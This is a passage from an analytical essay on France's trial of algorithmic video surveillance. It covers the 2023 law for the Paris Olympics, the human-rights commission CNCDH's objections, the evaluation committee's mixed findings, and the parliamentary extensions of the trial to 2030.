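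| Voluntary passport gate | Allowed, because it is not remote identification (inferred) | Allowed with free and informed consent | Allowed with free and informed consent (inferred) | Banned |

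## The Olympic camera experiment and the CNCDH's objections

The senators who wanted to test facial recognition proposed a temporary law with strict limits and an outside evaluation. A law of May 2023 set up much the same arrangement for a less intrusive technology, algorithmic video surveillance (VSA), ahead of the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in Paris. That trial is some guide to what might happen to a trial of facial recognition.

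### How the trial worked

Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 let software analyse live images from surveillance cameras and drones until 31 March 2025. The only permitted purpose was to protect sports, recreational and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people. The cameras had to be at the venue, near it, or on the transport and roads leading there. Article 10 also ruled out facial recognition, any other biometric identification, any use of biometric data and any automatic link with other files. (An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale later borrowed these safeguards for another proposal.)

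A decree of August 2023 listed the eight events the software could look for: an abandoned object, a weapon, a person or vehicle moving against the usual flow, someone in a forbidden zone, a person on the ground after a fall, a crowd movement, a crowd that is too dense, and the start of a fire.

Suppose the police want to use VSA at a railway station on the night of a concert. The prefect first has to authorise it for that place and period. Technicians and users then calibrate the software, for example by marking a forbidden zone on the image or choosing how many people make a platform too crowded. On the night, the software analyses the images and alerts the control room when it detects one of the events. An operator looks at the screen and decides whether to ignore the alert or send someone. The alert cannot by itself justify a decision about an individual.

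The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes took part. The first test was at a Depeche Mode concert on 3 March 2024. Cannes used software from Videtics, and the other three used software from its competitor Wintics.

The law also required the government to send parliament an evaluation before the trial ended. A decree gave this task to the Comité d'évaluation, a committee with an independent chair. Its members included MPs, senators, outside experts and representatives of the services that used the software. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées*, came out in January 2025.

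The government's case for VSA is that operators cannot watch every screen. The committee gave the example of the SNCF, which has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, or more than a thousand cameras per operator. The CNCDH did not dispute the problem, but it noted that the state planned to triple, over five years, the money for cameras in a fund that helps local authorities buy them. The state is thus partly responsible for there being more cameras than operators can watch. Staff also still have to check each alert from the software and perhaps go and look, and the committee found that the system was useful only where there were enough people to do so.

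### The objections of June 2024

The CNCDH adopted its opinion on public surveillance unanimously, about a month before the Games opened. It accepted that VSA intrudes less on privacy than facial recognition. It was most concerned about software that looks for "abnormal" behaviour, because any departure from the norm then becomes suspect. It did not particularly object to some of the eight events, but it singled out movement against the usual flow, which it thought could lead to unnecessary alerts and unjustified police stops. It also wondered how crowded a place would have to be before users of the software considered it too crowded.

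More accurate software would not resolve the objection about movement. A program may correctly detect that a man is walking the wrong way through a station when he is only going back for a bag he forgot.

The CNCDH was also uneasy about private companies' role in defining what is normal. The companies usually select the software's training images, and some programs also learn regular patterns from what the cameras film after installation. In the Olympic trial the companies had less freedom, because the government chose the events the software would detect and the users helped with the calibration. The companies' choice of training images probably matters most for events such as crowd movements, which nobody can define by drawing a line on a screen.

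Article 10 required developers to prevent bias, but the CNCDH thought this safeguard unworkable because the biases a program has picked up are almost impossible to identify. If hoods were common in the training images, for instance, the program might associate them with danger. That example applies better to software that looks for suspicious people than to this trial, since fires and abandoned bags have little to do with how people dress. The CNCDH added that users can discriminate through the settings, for example by choosing to detect a type of vehicle that one group tends to drive.

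It did think discrimination would be detectable in the results, and wanted every user to check for it and correct it. This is sensible but hard to do, because someone would have to record the apparent origin of the people the software flags, and French law tightly restricts such records.

The human operator was supposed to be another safeguard, but the CNCDH was not convinced, because people tend to follow a computer's suggestions (automation bias). The system also recorded every alert, which gave operators another reason to act on them, since they might have to explain ignoring an alert that turned out to matter but probably wouldn't have to explain sending a patrol for nothing.

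The CNCDH also criticised the information given to the public. Signs about ordinary cameras are rare, small and easy to miss, and early reports from the trial suggested that notices about VSA were hard to read or even find. People who hear about "augmented" cameras in the media, without knowing what the software detects, may feel more closely watched than they are. Clear notices could correct that mistake, though some people would presumably first learn from them that software was analysing the footage.

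The authorities that use the cameras write their own impact assessments, which deal with data protection rather than other rights such as the freedom to demonstrate. The CNCDH thought the CNIL had too few staff to inspect every town and lacked the means to check technical matters such as bias.

After all this, it is surprising that none of the ten recommendations asks parliament to ban VSA or to stop the trial. Apart from the renewed call for a ban on biometric identification, most are about cameras in general:

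- The security code should require every camera system to be necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory.
- Anyone applying to install cameras should assess their effect on people's rights and freedoms, and the public should have access to an official map of them.
- The CNIL should get more staff, and the people who watch the images should get training, including on how machine learning works.
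- The prefect should need the approval of a departmental commission before authorising cameras or drones. The commission would publish an annual report, and a person chosen by the Defender of Rights would replace the expert whom the prefect now picks.

The last of these is the strongest, because it would give a local body a veto where it now only advises. But its wording covers installing cameras and using drones, so it might not apply when police add software to existing cameras. On automation bias, the CNCDH only asked the authorities to think about how to keep operators independent.

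### Case by case, or not at all

A position on "augmented" cameras that the CNIL published in July 2022 helps explain why the recommendations are mild. The CNIL wrote that it makes no sense to judge such systems as a whole and that the risks of each must be considered. The CNCDH endorsed this view in 2024, pointing out that software that detects fires affects people's rights much less than software that automatically follows a person. It also joined the CNIL in calling for a democratic debate on VSA.

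According to a text published by the Assemblée nationale, the CNIL held in 2022 that cameras could not carry such software without a specific law to regulate it strictly. The CNIL (2024) confirmed in December 2024 that, outside the Olympic trial, live analysis in public places was in principle illegal unless its purpose was purely statistical.

La Quadrature du Net opposes all use of VSA. In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), it argues that the authorities are introducing the technology through a "strategy of small steps" that gets people used to it and prevents a real debate. This claim is more about politics than about any one use. A camera that detects smoke may threaten nobody's freedom, but once towns have bought the software, a minister may find it easier to add other uses. The list of eight events is in a decree, which the government can change without a vote in parliament.

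### What the evaluation found

The committee's verdict varied a good deal from one event to another.

| Event | How well the software detected it | How useful this was in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden zone; movement against the flow | Satisfactory overall | More useful than the rest |
| Crowd density | Satisfactory overall | Limited so far |
| Crowd movements | Still uncertain | Limited so far |
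| Abandoned objects; firearms | Uneven | Limited so far for abandoned objects |
| Fires; people on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | Very uncertain |

These verdicts are somewhat uncertain, because the Comité d'évaluation had trouble measuring performance. False alarms are fairly easy to count, since an operator can open the image and see that nothing is wrong, though the committee found some cases hard to classify. Finding the events the software missed requires someone to watch all the footage. The trial could therefore give a better idea of how many alerts were wrong than of how many abandoned bags went undetected.

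The Games were a poor test. Users had only about four months to calibrate the software beforehand, and early adjustments were difficult because the law allowed them to run it only to protect actual events. The Paris police then chose a rather limited deployment. Police, soldiers, transport staff, private guards and volunteers were everywhere, so an automatic alert was seldom the quickest way to learn of a problem. The committee concluded that VSA had been less useful during the Games than at ordinary concerts and matches, even though parliament had used the Games to justify the trial.

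The CNCDH had been right about public information, since the committee also found that the public knew too little. The findings on operators are more mixed. The software did not show them why it had raised an alert, which would make the alert harder to dispute. But the software led to very few interventions, so there was no sign of patrols rushing after every alert. That may just reflect the small scale of the trial and the number of officers already on the spot.

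The CNCDH had cited the detection of movement against the flow as a sign of an excessively standardised idea of public order, but such movement proved to be among the events that the software detected best and that users found most helpful to detect. Banning that use would therefore deprive at least the people who run stations and stadiums of a useful tool. The committee judged that the trial, as it stood, did not infringe public freedoms in either its design or its operation. This counts against the CNCDH's more sweeping worries, but a small trial under strict rules is little evidence about permanent use across a city.

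### The CNCDH's reading of the results

The CNCDH returned to the subject on 14 October 2025, while parliament was debating a bill on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps. *Les libertés à l'épreuve des grands événements* (2025), also adopted unanimously, includes VSA in a much broader criticism of Olympic security. The CNCDH wrote that the evaluations by the committee, the deputies and the senators agreed that VSA had made no significant contribution to the security of the Games.

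This fairly summarises what the committee found about the Games. However, the supporting footnote quotes the committee on a different point, that the trial provides no basis for a general judgement on AI in video surveillance. The trial therefore cannot establish whether VSA is useful or useless in general. The CNCDH also left out the committee's description of the system's practical value as "limited but real".

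The parliamentary reports were also inconclusive. The Sénat found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and reported that all four users had praised the technology. A March 2025 report from the Assemblée nationale called VSA an interesting tool but said it was too early to assess it. As the CNCDH acknowledged, both reports favoured a longer trial.

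The weak results still help the CNCDH's case, because it thinks the state must show that an interference with people's freedom is necessary. On that view, an inconclusive trial is a good reason not to make VSA permanent. It is less clearly a reason to refuse a second trial meant to get a better answer. But people walking past the cameras are under the same surveillance during a trial, and if inconclusive results always justify another one, the trials could continue indefinitely. Supporters of an extension would have a better case if they said in advance what results would make them drop their support, and designed the new trial to measure them.

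The CNCDH advised parliament not to extend the trial, "at least" in the form set out in the 2023 law. It accepted that the authorities could test VSA for civil protection, such as detecting fires and following their spread, and for protecting critical infrastructure, because these uses have little effect on people's rights.

Detecting fires was one of the things the software did worst. The CNCDH still wanted to test this use because it chose uses by their effect on rights, not by their performance, so the safest use may also be one of the least ready. Guarding critical infrastructure looks more promising, because the software was good at detecting people in forbidden zones. However, the CNCDH did not define critical infrastructure, and a minister might apply the term to a large railway station, which is crowded all day, as well as to a power station, where hardly anyone walks along the fence.

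### From 2025 to 2030

On 1 October 2024, three months before the evaluation was due, Prime Minister Michel Barnier told the National Assembly that the government would extend the method tried out at the Games. He was speaking about Olympic security in general, but an amendment to a transport security bill soon proposed extending the camera trial. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a submission to the Council on another law. The trial had already expired on 31 March.

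Parliament revived the experiment through the law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Games, with a new end date of 31 December 2027. For almost a year before the law, police had no legal basis for using VSA live. Although the law is about the Games, the trial is due to end more than two years before they begin, and La Quadrature du Net called the Games a pretext.

Four months later, parliament extended the trial again in a broad law on public order known as Ripost. The Constitutional Council upheld most of that law on 14 August 2026 but struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). Article 50, which covers VSA, remains in the law, and the trial now runs until 31 December 2030.

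In the text that the Assemblée nationale adopted on 21 July, the purpose is still to prevent terrorism and serious harm to people, but police no longer need an event. They can also use VSA in and around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to these risks, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister decides which places are on the list. The length of a permit depends on the case:

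| Where or how police use VSA | Maximum length of a permit |
|---|---|
| At and around events, and on the transport and roads serving them | One month, renewable |
| Places exposed to exceptional circumstances | Three months, renewable |
| Places permanently at risk | As long as the permit for the cameras themselves |
| Drones | As long as the permit for the drone |

La Quadrature du Net warned that repeatedly renewing three-month permits could make the surveillance almost permanent. For places permanently at risk, the law goes further, because a camera permit normally lasts five years, longer than the rest of the trial. The authorities must suspend a permit once its conditions no longer hold, but it is hard to see when that would happen if the risk is permanent. The authorities have also interpreted risk broadly so far. La Quadrature's examples include Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain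 football matches.

Parliament thus did roughly the opposite of what the CNCDH had advised, which was to restrict the trial to fires and infrastructure. It kept the general purpose and added places. It also moved the deadline for the next evaluation from 2027 to 2030, extending the trial a second time before anyone could have assessed the first extension. The senators' proposed trial of facial recognition relies on the same kind of expiry date. With VSA, the government did present evidence, but it was inconclusive, and parliament still extended and expanded the trial.

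However, not all of the "small steps" that La Quadrature du Net predicted have happened. Article 50 did not change the ban on facial recognition and biometric data. A joint committee of both chambers also rejected an amendment that would have legalised similar software in supermarkets. Shops use this software widely, although La Quadrature says the CNIL and the Council of State have found it illegal.
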